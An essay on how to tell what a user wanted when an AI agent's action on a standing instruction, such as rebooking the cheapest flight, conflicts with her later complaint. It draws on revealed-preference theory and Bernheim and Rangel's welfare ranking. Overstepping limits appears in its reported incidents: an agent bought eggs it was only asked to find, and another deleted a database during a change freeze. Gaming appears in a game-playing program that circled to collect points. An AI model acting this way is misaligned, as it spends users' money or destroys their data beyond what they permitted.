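# Inferring what a user really wanted after an AI agent acted on standing instructions

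## When an earlier instruction and a later reaction conflict

An AI agent takes actions for a person, such as booking a trip, editing files or paying for an order, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers. The person it acts for is its principal, usually the user. Principals often steer agents with standing instructions, which are general directions given in advance to cover cases they have not yet seen. After the agent acts in such a case, the principal's later reaction may be to complain, undo the action, request a refund or simply accept the result. The instruction and the reaction are both evidence of what the principal wanted, and they can support opposite conclusions.

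One example will serve throughout. In January a user tells her agent, "If my flight is cancelled, rebook the cheapest one." In March the airline cancels, and three flights still have seats:

| Flight | Stops | Price | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | two | $120 | same evening |
| B | none | $200 | same evening |
| C | two | $150 | next morning |

The agent books A. When the user sees the booking, she says she wanted B. Nobody wanted C, which costs more than A, has as many stops and keeps her waiting until morning.

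### Four questions in one

Asking what she really wanted conflates four questions: what she meant in January, what she authorized, what she prefers now, and what is good for her.

Read literally, "the cheapest one" picks out A. But she may have been thinking of ordinary rebookings, where the cheapest seat is slightly worse than the next cheapest, and have meant something like "don't spend more than you need to." People often leave such things unspecified until an agent's actions bring them up. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks alongside an agent. Participants reported that they often had not stated a preference, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent go against it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found a similar pattern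 in 20,574 logged sessions between software developers and coding agents. In 27% of the breakdowns they identified, the agent had misread what the developer intended, and in 44% of those misreadings the developer had left a consequential gap in the request. One agent, told to add pagination, made a reasonable guess and built infinite scrolling, but the developer wanted pages to click through.

Authorization is permission for the agent to take a kind of action, which is different from liking the result. "Rebook" gives the agent permission to spend money, and "cheapest" limits how much. On that reading, the agent had permission to buy A but not B, even though she now says she wanted B. If the agent had bought B and she had objected to the extra $80, she would have had a stronger complaint than she has now. Neither her saved card nor a run of past approvals settles what she authorized. *Artificial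 Id* (2026), a paper on agents that act under lasting delegation, argues that holding a user's credential is insufficient evidence that she authorized a particular action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, advises designers to keep what an agent is allowed to do separate from what the user intended, and warns that people who keep clicking "approve" may simply be tired.

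Her present preference may be harder to infer than it seems. She has seen the flights and says she prefers B, but she said so after the agent had acted, and nobody has yet asked her to pay the $80.

Which option is good for her is another question. A may be if she will miss the $80 at the end of the month, and B may be if she has to be alert for an interview the next morning. She could be wrong about this in January, in March, or both times.

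These answers can come apart without anything odd going on. Suppose she never takes connecting flights, and in January meant "the cheapest direct one" without thinking to say so. Then she meant B, her words authorized A, and she prefers B now. Suppose also that she is behind on her rent and will have forgotten the two stops by the weekend. Then A was better for her. None of the four answers favors C, however, so the whole dispute is about A and B. (Economists have built a ranking on agreement of roughly this kind, the unambiguous choice relation, which comes up later.)

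### The question behind behavioral welfare economics

Standard welfare economics judges what is good for people by what they choose. An observer infers a person's ranking of options, her revealed preference, from her choices and treats whatever ranks higher as better for her. This works when her choices are consistent with one another, but behavioral economists have found many cases in which people's choices are not. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) asks how choices can support a standard of welfare at all if they are "neither fully rational nor completely coherent". That question is about what is good for the chooser, not, or at least not directly, about what she meant or permitted.

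Some economists answer it by assuming that coherent objectives lie behind the incoherent choices and trying to recover them. Others try to measure well-being directly. Bernheim thinks both approaches have serious problems. To illustrate the difficulty of recovering objectives, he describes a person who must split a prize with a partner. The person always picks the fair split to avoid feeling guilty, but he might be happier if someone else imposed the unfair split and left him richer and blameless. No one could learn this from his choices, because he is responsible whenever he chooses. The worry applies fairly well to agents. Our traveler might never bring herself to pay $200 for a flight, but she might still be happiest when her agent has done it for her.

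Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, instead define welfare in terms of choice itself, keeping whatever is consistent in a person's choices and accepting ambiguity about the rest. They consider a planner who must choose for someone who picks x over y at one time and y over x at another. One could remove the contradiction by treating "x chosen on Monday" and "x chosen on Tuesday" as different goods. Bernheim and Rangel reply that the planner would then have no choices to rely on, because the option becomes "x chosen by the planner", which the person has never accepted or refused. A car's color is the same whoever picks it, so a planner can sensibly ask which color the person would take, but the timing of a choice belongs to the chooser and changes when someone else takes over the decision. They therefore class timing as an ancillary condition, a feature of the setting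 that may change a choice but does not count as part of the options' value, which means the two choices really do conflict.

An agent that rebooks a flight is much like that planner. The user seems to favor A in January and favors B in March, and the agent cannot resolve the conflict by treating A in January and A in March as different options. The analogy fails on permission. Nobody in this literature asks whether the planner had permission to choose, but a user can ask whether her agent did, and she may be right to complain even when the agent has improved her life.

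### The agent's task and the auditor's

After the complaint, the agent has to decide whether to keep A, switch to B if the fare rules allow, or ask her. It also has to decide what "the cheapest one" will mean the next time an airline cancels. It should use everything it knows, including the complaint. A person who rejects one action may or may not be rejecting the whole approach. Here, "I wanted B" could mean "change this booking" or "stop booking cheap flights." This ambiguity matters a great deal, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems deal with it explicitly.

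Here the instruction clearly applied, but that can be hard to determine when a user has several standing instructions on file. *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (2023) tested language models on about 2,400 dialogues, each paired with a user's stored preferences, and the best method produced exactly the right commands only 46% of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, but finding the relevant instruction is still a separate step from interpreting it.

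An auditor must judge a past action by what the agent could have known when it acted. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a paper on detecting errors by agents that operate computers, gives a suitable definition. An action is aligned if the agent takes it in service of the user's instruction, if it has no unauthorized or undesired consequences, and if one can reasonably interpret it as contributing to the task. The judge must decide before the action runs, and an action can be aligned even if it fails or isn't the best one available. Booking A plainly served the instruction and advanced the task, so the dispute is over whether its consequences were "undesired". Since the judge can't see the outcome, that has to mean something like "undesired so far as anyone could tell at the time."

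So the auditor can use the complaint only as some evidence of what the user meant in January. Evidence that the agent could have known this would have to come from elsewhere, such as two years of direct flights in her booking history. An auditor who treats the complaint as evidence of what the agent could have known will find fault with every agent whose principal changes her mind. The agent can make the opposite mistake, and treat being found not at fault as a reason to book the two-stop flight again.

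Auditors also bring their own expectations. When Tang and colleagues had a language model extract breakdowns from their logs, a second pass discarded 46% of the records as unsupported by the evidence. An earlier sample had shown that the model repeatedly flagged agents for departing from a standard of good behavior that the model itself had supplied, when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. Similarly, an auditor who hates connecting flights may be inclined to judge booking A an error.

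### Rival targets for an AI system

Designers of AI systems face a version of the same problem before any user complains, because they have to decide which sense of "what the user wants" a system should serve. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things a system could follow: the user's instructions, her expressed intentions, her revealed preferences, the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed, her interests, or values, meaning what the system morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it.

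If the agent follows instructions, the traveler gets option A, which has two stops. Gabriel's objection to following instructions is that an agent can take them too literally. His examples are King Midas and a game-playing program that was supposed to win a boat race but drove in circles collecting points. Two stops are far less serious than what happened to Midas, but the traveler has the same kind of complaint, that the agent did what they said and not what they wanted.

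Following the user's intention would fix that, if the user had one. Gabriel notes that a system may need to understand much of the surrounding culture and practice to grasp what someone means. It will also meet situations for which the principal formed no clear intention. He cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions belong to plans, which are typically partial and leave details for people to fill in later. "Rebook the cheapest one" looks like a partial plan, and the agent filled in the details in March.

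Revealed preferences are useful because a system can observe behavior. But many different sets of wants would produce the same behavior, and people reveal preferences only about choices they face, so there is little evidence about rare situations. People also choose things that harm them. Gabriel, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, adds that people who have had little may come to expect little. The traveler's long history of cheap, uncomfortable flights might reflect what she likes, or only what she has got used to.

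A system that served her interests would at least not help her harm herself, but it would need some account of what those interests are. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes three families of theory that could disagree about our flights. A hedonist cares about the balance of pleasure over pain, and so would weigh the tedium of two stops against whatever the $80 would have bought. A desire theorist would ask whether her wish for B carries more weight than her longer-standing wish to save money. An objective-list theorist would consider goods such as health or close relationships, whether or not she cares about them. The same work warns developers against attending to preferences or intentions alone, because what a user prefers may not be good for her. The constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models has a different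 emphasis. It asks the models to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them." The two positions are compatible, since B might be bad for her and still be hers to choose.

Permission is different from all six candidates. Buying B could have matched the traveler's intentions and interests, but the agent would still have spent $80 without her permission.

### Conflicts in the record

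Disputes of this kind occur. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) started with 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and "agent" or "bot" in the titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then checked these against the news reports and excluded 255 because the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure did not involve interactions between the agent and the people around it, which left 695.

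Two of the researchers then described what had broken down in a random 200 of these incidents and grouped the descriptions. The team revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds until they had 12 failure modes. An incident can show more than one mode. The team also coded the agent's autonomy in each incident as low if a person was involved each time the agent contributed (453 incidents), or high if the agent took the lead while the person delegated, approved or watched (242).

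| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 45 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | 6 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 |
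| | No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioral drift | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 |

Every mode appears at both levels, so keeping a person involved at each step does not rule any of them out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a product of their method. They derived the modes from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents, and one weighted toward autonomous agents might have yielded different categories.

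The largest group, boundary violation, is the closest to our subject and covers agents that went beyond what the user understood she had delegated. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. He may well have wanted eggs, but he had only asked the agent to find them, and wanting them didn't give it permission to buy. The traveler's case is harder because "rebook" does authorize a purchase, and the dispute is about which one. Other incidents need no inference. When Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's database during an explicit freeze on changes, it went against what he meant, what he had permitted and what he wanted.

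The table cannot be used to estimate how common these failures are, because public collections overrepresent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in the English-language press. A minor failure, such as a two-stop flight, will not make the news. The researchers coded what the source reports showed and did not try to infer anyone's intentions.

The coding logs are a better source on everyday friction. Tang and colleagues confirmed 16,118 breakdowns, and in 90.5% of them the only harm to the developer was extra effort and lost trust. The agent violated a constraint the developer had explicitly stated in 38% of breakdowns and misread an intention in 27%. The researchers counted a breakdown only if the developer pushed back in the conversation, so the count excludes developers who fixed the problem without comment. They assessed only instructions and intentions because they thought chat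 logs could not support reliable judgments about preferences or interests.

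## What an instruction or a complaint shows about a preference

Economists have been more willing to infer preferences, though usually from what people choose rather than what they say. Paul Samuelson introduced the method in 1938. At the time, economists explained purchases by "utility", an unobservable number that is higher for options a person likes more. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson wanted to get the same predictions from restrictions on observable choices alone.

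### The weak axiom

Economists now call his restriction the weak axiom of revealed preference. Write C(S) for the option a person chooses from a menu S. For any two different options x and y:

If x = C(S) and y ∈ S, then y ≠ C(T) for every menu T that contains x.

In words, once she has taken x when she could have had y, she never takes y when she could have x.

If the traveler had picked a flight herself in March and taken A from {A, B, C}, an observer could conclude that she ranks A above B and C, but would learn nothing about how she ranks B against C. Taking B on a later trip when A was also available would then violate the axiom.

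She could still choose in a circle without breaking the weak axiom, taking A over B, B over C and C over A from three menus of two. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger condition that rules out circles of any length. Anyone who meets it chooses as if maximizing some utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite record of choices. An observer can use the function to predict what she would take from menus she has never faced, which is roughly what we would like an agent to do. Many AI systems already work on this assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the field for deriving people's preferences "in a more or less direct manner" from their choices.

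But checking only for consistency can miss a bad choice. The rule "book the cheapest" satisfies the weak axiom because it ranks flights by price, so it ranks C, at $150, above B, at $200. If A had sold out, an agent following the rule would have left her waiting until morning for a two-stop flight to save $50.

### What she thought she was choosing

In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference because they cannot do without unobservable states of mind, such as belief. Beck repeats an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will mispredict what he eats next. If the traveler believed in January that every flight on her route was nonstop, we likewise can't infer from "the cheapest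 one" how she feels about stops.

The difficulty is greater in game theory, where a player cares about outcomes that only her opponent can choose between. She never chooses among those outcomes herself, so her choices can't reveal how she ranks them. A person who delegates is in much the same position. The traveler cares whether the agent books A or B, but the only choice she made was to give the instruction.

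Thoma (2020) replies in *In defence of revealed preference theory* that economists need beliefs only to describe the options. On this view, Sam chose "a spoonful of avocado", and his choice does reveal a preference for that. According to Beck, Thoma holds that a description should fit what the person believes about her possible actions and their consequences, and should include any feature she perceives that affects her choice. Beck objects that a feature affects her choice because she cares about it, so an economist who knows which features to include already knows something about her motives.

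Beck's objection seems right if the aim is to keep motives out of economics, but an agent is trying to learn the traveler's motives. It is better off with the view that Dietrich and List (2016) defend in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, that preferences and beliefs are real things behind behavior, much as electrons are behind what physicists observe. The agent can still use Thoma's conditions as practical advice. It should describe the flights as the traveler pictured them in January and try to find out whether two stops would have changed her answer.

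### Menus and commitments

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, describes a dinner guest who would like an apple. Only one is left in the bowl, so she politely takes nothing, but she would have taken one if there had been two. If x is taking nothing, y is taking the first apple and z is taking the second, she chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, although there is nothing wrong with her reasoning. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or norms.

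Flight B has the same problem as the last apple. It is the most expensive flight on the list, so the traveler may feel that taking it is extravagant. If the list also included a more expensive flight, at $400, she might take B without hesitation.

The usual reply is that "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, so the guest never contradicts herself. This is reasonable, and Thoma's second condition would require it. But every such split leaves fewer choices to compare. If no two menus shared an option, no two choices could conflict, and we could learn nothing about one choice from another. Somebody has to decide which splits are reasonable, and in the apple case we decide by knowing about table manners. We can therefore keep the axiom this way only by accepting Sen's point that choices alone don't show whether someone is consistent.

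Sen raised a different worry in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. He called it sympathy when other people's suffering makes you feel worse and you act to relieve it, and commitment when their suffering doesn't make you feel worse but you act because you think it is wrong. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a summary of the essay, describes acting on commitment as choosing something that leads to an outcome we do not subjectively prefer.

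Suppose the traveler works for a small charity that pays for her flights. She asks for the cheapest flight because she thinks the donors' money should go elsewhere. She would enjoy B more, and would have told you that in January. When she sees the booking and says she wanted B, she is only grumbling, and an agent that switched her to B would be helping her break her own rule.

One can reply that she does prefer A, all things considered. Hausman takes this view in later work, where he treats a preference as a ranking by everything the person considers relevant, including duties. Her choice then does reveal her preference, but that preference is no longer a guide to what is good for her. Welfare economists wanted preferences to be both revealed by choice and a guide to the person's good.

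### What choices cannot show on their own

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that no amount of choice data could settle what is good for someone. They develop the argument further in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), with a deliberately absurd example. Let u(x | S) be how well off a person is when she ends up with x from menu S, and suppose that

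u(death | {death}) > u(cake | {cake})

u(cake | {cake, death}) > u(death | {cake, death})

A person might choose cake over a painful death whenever she has the choice, yet be happiest if someone imposed the death on her. No choice she makes could disprove this. We could ask her to choose between the menu {death} and the menu {cake}, but then both outcomes are available to her again, so she chooses the cake. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that we rule this possibility out by common sense, not by observing her choices.

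Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, strong defenders of choice-based economics, infer more about preferences by studying choices between menus. Someone who picks the menu {apple} over {apple, candy} apparently finds candy tempting and wants it to be unavailable. A standing instruction can work the same way. The traveler may have asked in January for the cheapest flight because she knew she would want to splurge when she was tired and stranded in March. Her complaint would then express the impulse she was guarding against. But Gul and Pesendorfer also assume that someone who keeps candy on the menu cannot be better off without it. Kőszegi and Rabin disagree, because a person might keep it there to avoid admitting that she is too weak to resist it.

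Kőszegi and Rabin are more hopeful about correcting for mistakes. They find a case where the preference is obvious, use it to detect the mistake, and then correct for it elsewhere. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads three times. A person chooses a bet paying $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one paying $120 on heads and $90 on tails. She gives up $2.50 on average to win more on tails. After three tails, she does the reverse. Since she presumably likes money equally well whichever way a coin lands, she must believe that the side that hasn't come up is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy.

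After three heads, she prefers a bet that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. We can infer that she likes oranges more than apples, because she gave up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, which she wrongly thought more likely. Someone who insisted she was rational could explain her bets equally well by saying she enjoys betting on a change of side, but then we couldn't infer which fruit she prefers. So an observer who is willing to call something a mistake can sometimes learn more about what a person wants.

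### The instruction as a choice among policies

In January the traveler did not choose a flight. She chose a policy, a rule that picks a flight in each situation that might arise. Let p(s) be how likely she thought situation s was, π(s) the flight that policy π picks there, u how much she likes the result, and k(π) the trouble of working the policy out and saying it. If she chose sensibly, she took the policy with the highest value of

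Σ p(s) u(π(s)) − k(π)

out of those that occurred to her. Her choice tells us about this total. It doesn't tell us that "the cheapest one" wins in every situation.

A sensible person who would choose B in March could give exactly the instruction she gave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she expected 95 in 100 cancellations to be ordinary ones, where the cheapest flight has one short stop that doesn't bother her and costs $20 less than a nonstop. In the other five, as in March, the cheapest flight saves $80 but has two stops, which she would pay $130 to avoid, so the rule leaves her $50 worse off. "The cheapest one" still beats "a nonstop" by an average of 0.95 × $20 − 0.05 × $50 = $16.50 per cancellation. Adding "but book a nonstop if the cheapest has two stops" would gain her only another $2.50 per cancellation on average, so she might reasonably not bother to think of it.

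The traveler's attitude to risk also matters, because a standing instruction covers cases she cannot foresee. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine two diners, Nate and Kate, who both think one restaurant is more than twice as good as another but know they have only a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate tries the better restaurant, while Kate goes to the other, where a table is certain. Two travelers could likewise feel the same about stops and money but give different instructions because one of them dreads the small chance of a $900 rebooking. She says "cheapest" mainly to avoid a huge bill, and may not have had a $200 one in mind.

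An instruction is also partly a forecast of what one will want later, and people forecast this badly. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment by Louis Giordano and colleagues in which heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a substitute drug. Addicts who were satiated when asked offered significantly less than those who were craving, although the dose and the future time were the same. Someone comfortable at home in January may similarly underestimate how much she will mind a second connection.

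So the instruction is good evidence that price matters a lot to her and that she would take A over C, which is worse in every respect she is likely to care about. It is weaker evidence that she would take A over B, and how much weaker depends on how closely the March cancellation resembles the ones she had in mind. If $80 gaps between the cheapest flight and a nonstop are normal on her route and she knows it, the agent has a fairly strong case for A.

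### Preferences that went unstated

The web-agent study by Guo and colleagues gives some idea of how such gaps are discovered. Each of the 20 participants did ten tasks from an existing benchmark, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and ten of their own choosing. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed each action in the browser, and the participant could let it proceed, pause it or take over. The researchers report 2,748 steps by the agent and 1,476 by people. But their averages per task imply only about 500 steps by people, so it is unclear how much the participants stepped in.

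People stepped in to fix errors, to get past things the agent could not handle, and to correct it when it went against their preferences. Sometimes the agent had ignored a stated requirement, such as shoes "under $100". In other cases, like that of the toothpaste, the participant had never stated the preference. The researchers learned this from participants' comments after the tasks and did not count how often it happened. The comments also can't tell us whether people had a favorite brand all along or formed a view when the wrong tube appeared. (Robert Sugden, an economist whose critique comes up later, doubts that there is always a settled preference to find.)

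The team also trained models to predict when a user would intervene. On 251 test steps, 37 of which were interventions, their best model caught 8 and raised 8 false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 85.3%, the same as predicting that nobody ever intervenes. These are older models, and current ones may do better. The team had to leave one group of users out of this exercise because they never intervened. Their silence is a problem for an agent that learns from objections, because it might mean that they liked everything the agent did or only that they don't like to interrupt.

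Silence after a booking is ambiguous in the same way, because a traveler who never opens the confirmation email has not chosen A. A working paper by Beshears, Choi, Laibson and Madrian, summarized on the blog Healthcare Economist (2008), gives passive choice as one reason choices can misrepresent preferences, as when employees stay in whatever retirement plan their employer enrolled them in.

### The complaint as a choice from a new menu

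When the traveler says "I wanted B," the agent has already bought A, and she can keep it, pay to switch, or demand that someone else pay. She is no longer choosing from {A, B, C}, so we can't treat her complaint as a second choice from that menu that contradicts the first. What we can infer depends on the refund terms. Let v be the most she would pay to have B instead of A. On the original menu, she would have chosen B if v was more than $80. If she can return A for a full refund, switching still costs $80, but if A is nonrefundable, she has to pay the whole $200 for B. Assuming she cares only about the flights and the money, we can infer the following from her reaction.

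| What she does | If A is refundable | If A is nonrefundable |
|---|---|---|
| Pays to switch to B | v is at least $80 | v is at least $200 |
| Keeps A | v is at most $80 | v is at most $200 |
| Demands B at someone else's expense | v is more than $0 | v is more than $0 |
| Says "I wanted B" | v is probably more than $0 | v is probably more than $0 |

If she pays $200 to switch, that is strong evidence that she would have picked B in the first place. But if she keeps a nonrefundable A, we can't tell, because v might be $30 or $150. If it is $150, an agent that concluded she was content with A would be wrong. If she demands B at someone else's expense, we learn very little, since almost anyone would accept a nonstop flight for free.

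The assumption that she cares only about flights and money may also be false. She might pay to undo the booking on principle, because she is angry that the agent didn't ask. Her motive would then be closer to what Sen calls commitment than to a preference about stops, and the agent would learn more about when to consult her than about which flight to book.

Her words seem to deserve some weight even before she acts on them, although strict revealed preference theory would give them none. Talking commits her to nothing, but it lets her say what she would have chosen from options that no longer exist. If she says "I'd have paid the extra $80 for the nonstop", the agent learns about her preference in the original choice, which it cannot learn from her decision to keep a nonrefundable ticket. Hindsight may bias such a statement, but the statement is still more useful to the agent than "I wanted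 B".

So far the traveler has not contradicted herself. Whether her v is $50 or $130, she could sincerely give the January instruction and sincerely say in March that she wanted B. A would still be the right booking for her if v is $50, but B would be if it is $130. A refundable ticket is the closest test of which v she has, because it lets her choose again at the original prices. If she then pays the $80, and her instruction really was meant for cases like this one, her choices do conflict, and the agent needs a way to rank A and B that doesn't assume her choices are consistent.

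## Ranking options when a person's choices conflict

Suppose the traveler's choices really do conflict. If she had been asked in January to pick one of these three flights for a night like the one in March, she would have taken A. On the night itself, she takes B and pays the extra $80. In a 2009 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a way to rank options for someone like her without deciding which choice reflects what she really wants. Roughly, x ranks above y if she never picks y when she could have x. Their method leaves options unranked where her choices conflict.

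### Choice situations

A choice situation, written (X, d), pairs a menu X with an ancillary condition d. Here X is {A, B, C}, or some smaller set if seats have sold out, and d is either January or March. C(X, d) stands for whatever she is willing to choose in that situation. Economists call C a choice correspondence, and it can contain more than one option, because she may be happy with either of two. (It has nothing to do with flight C.)

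The analyst then decides which situations to take guidance from, a set Bernheim and Rangel call the welfare-relevant domain. An analyst who thinks people choose badly when stranded at an airport can leave March out, but has to say so and give a reason. Bernheim and Rangel assume that the person chooses something in every situation in the domain, and that every finite menu appears there under at least one condition. An agent working from a real user's records will rarely meet the second assumption.

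### The unambiguous choice relation

Their main tool is the unambiguous choice relation, P*:

x P* y if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in the domain where X contains both x and y.

A weaker version allows for ties. In this version, x R′ y means that whenever both are available, she is willing to choose y only when she is also willing to choose x. Roughly, x is no worse than y. If x R′ y holds but y R′ x does not, then x P′ y.

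P* and P′ differ only when she is sometimes willing to take either option. Suppose that in January she would take only A, but in March she would take A or B. Then A P′ B, because she is never willing to take B without also being willing to take A. But A P* B does not hold, because she is sometimes willing to take B. If she has a single favorite in every situation, the two relations are the same. When conditions never affect her choices and those choices satisfy the usual axioms, P* is the ordinary revealed preference ranking.

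Bernheim offers several reasons to treat "never chosen" as "worse". Choice may be the best proxy we have for well-being. If nobody could get her to take C over A without misleading, confusing or coercing her, then A is very likely better for her. Or one might hold, as some libertarians do, that people's choices deserve respect whether or not those choices make them happier. Bernheim admits that one can contrive counterexamples, but the presumption seems safe for a flight like C.

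### What the relation guarantees

P* need not be transitive, but it never forms a cycle. If A P* B, B P* C and C P* A, then on a menu with all three flights, A rules out B, B rules out C, and C rules out A, so she can't choose any of them. That contradicts the assumption that she always chooses something. The same argument works for a cycle of any length, so every finite menu contains at least one option with nothing ranked above it.

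Bernheim and Rangel prove something slightly stronger, that no cycle of "no worse than" comparisons can include even one P* comparison. If an agent keeps swapping her booking for one that is no worse, and at least one swap is for a flight that is unambiguously better, the original flight cannot rank as no worse than the final one. Nobody can use the agent's rankings to lead it through a cycle of swaps and charge a fee for each one.

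If she chooses y from a menu in some situation in the domain, then P* also cannot rank any x on that menu above y, because x P* y requires that she never choose y when x is available. The economists call y a weak individual welfare optimum, meaning that nothing on the menu is unambiguously better.

P* also ranks as much as any relation can without overruling her, which matters because a relation that ranked nothing would never overrule her either. Suppose a rival relation Q ranks x above y and P* doesn't. Then in some situation that counts, she was willing to take y when x was available. Q implies that she could have done better, so Q overrules her.

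Bernheim (2016) shows in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that P* is the only relation that has no circles, ranks x above y whenever she never takes y with x available, and never ranks an available option above the one she picked in a choice that counts. The result depends mostly on the last requirement, which is also the easiest to doubt. Someone who thinks that nine choices of B should outweigh one choice of A will reject it. Bernheim replies that analysts should already have removed any identifiable mistakes when they decided which choices count.

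One consequence is that an option can be optimal on a menu from which a person would never choose it. Bernheim and Rangel's example, loosely based on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper, is a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavor but takes nothing when there are thirty. With thirty flavors, taking nothing is optimal because he chooses it. Strawberry is also optimal because he picks it over each alternative when the decision is less overwhelming.

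### The three flights

Assume that her January ranking is A, B, C and her March ranking is B, A, C. She would then choose as follows.

| Menu | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | A | B |
| {A, C} | A | A |
| {B, C} | B | B |
| {A, B, C} | A | B |

She never takes C when A or B is available, so A and B both rank above C (A P* C and B P* C). She takes A over B in January and B over A in March, so neither ranks above the other. When all three are available, A and B are both optimal and C is not.

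The January column ranks B above C on the assumption that she would have paid the extra $50 for B if asked then. Read literally, her instruction would put C above B. If she would have followed that price rule, she would have chosen C from {B, C}, and B and C would be unranked as well. So the agent needs to know what she would have chosen, which her instruction doesn't fully determine.

If we drop January from the domain, then B P* A and the ranking is B, A, C. If we drop March instead, then A P* B and the ranking is A, B, C. In general, removing situations can only add P* rankings, and adding situations can only remove them. The choice between A and B therefore depends entirely on which situations the analyst counts.

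Even when the approach leaves A and B unranked, it can set limits on how much more B is worth to her. Suppose she would pay at most $50 extra for B in January and at most $100 extra in March. Then B ranks above A if the difference in fares is less than $50, and A ranks above B if it is more than $100. Between those amounts, P* does not rank them, and the actual difference of $80 falls there. Bernheim gives the example of a man with two football tickets who would accept no less than $50 or $60 for them, depending on how the question is framed. The tickets are worth between $50 and $60 to him, and Bernheim does not try to narrow the range further. With a range like this, an agent could conclude that a nonstop costing only $30 more was the better flight by her own judgment in both months, though it would still need permission to spend the money.

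We get the same ranking if we imagine a January self and a March self who must agree. Both put A and B above C, but they disagree about which of A and B is better. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* always matches this kind of unanimous ranking if every menu appears under every condition and the traveler chooses under each condition as if maximizing some utility function. Our table meets both requirements. But Bernheim warns against reading P* as a way of adding up conflicting preferences. Two theories of what goes on in her head might predict the same choices, yet aggregating the preferences in each theory might rank the flights differently. P* would be the same under both, because it depends only on the choices. An agent can therefore use P* without believing that the traveler has several selves, or even one stable set of preferences.

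### When the record is thin

The table contains eight choices. A real log would contain one or two, and perhaps none in this form, since she gave a rule in January and reacted to a booking in March. The number of menus also grows quickly, because n options make 2ⁿ − n − 1 menus of two or more. Three flights make 4 menus and ten make 1,013, before we multiply by the number of conditions.

Bernheim and Rangel use three options, a, b and c, to show what can go wrong. There are no ancillary conditions, and the person chooses as follows:

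- a from {a, b}
- b from {b, c}
- c from {a, c}
- a from {a, b, c}

With all four choices, a P* b and b P* c, but a and c are unranked because he takes c from the pair and a from the full menu. On the full menu, a is the only optimum. If nobody had seen him choose from the full menu, nothing in the record would contradict c P* a. P* would then be circular, with each option ranked below another, so someone choosing for him from all three would have no optimal option. The proof that P* has no circles would not apply, because it relies on knowing what he would take from the full menu.

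Bouacida and Martin (2017), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, applied P* to ten years of grocery purchases by 1,190 people living alone and found that it contained cycles for 21% of them.

A short log can also make P* look more decisive than it should. Suppose the log shows only that she once took flight A over flight B. She has never taken B when A was available, so A P* B, but that ranking rests on a single choice. If the log has no situation in which both flights were available, the definition holds trivially in both directions, so each flight ranks above the other. So an agent that sees no conflict in a short log has learned very little about whether her choices conflict.

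The missing choices have to be filled in, which Bernheim and Rangel leave to a "positive model", a theory that predicts what she would choose. Bernheim suggests extrapolating from the choices we do have, running experiments, or predicting choices from other evidence, such as how satisfied people say they are with each outcome. Other economists include a model of human error in the prediction and infer preferences from that. With any of these methods, mistakes in the predictions carry over to P*. P* is then guaranteed never to overrule a prediction about her, which is much less reassuring than a guarantee never to overrule her.

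### Features of an option and conditions of a choice

The table treats the month as an ancillary condition because making it part of the option would leave the agent, like Bernheim and Rangel's planner, with no relevant choices to follow. By the same test, any other feature of a decision belongs to the option if it affects only what the person will experience, and is ancillary if it concerns the act of choosing, even in part.

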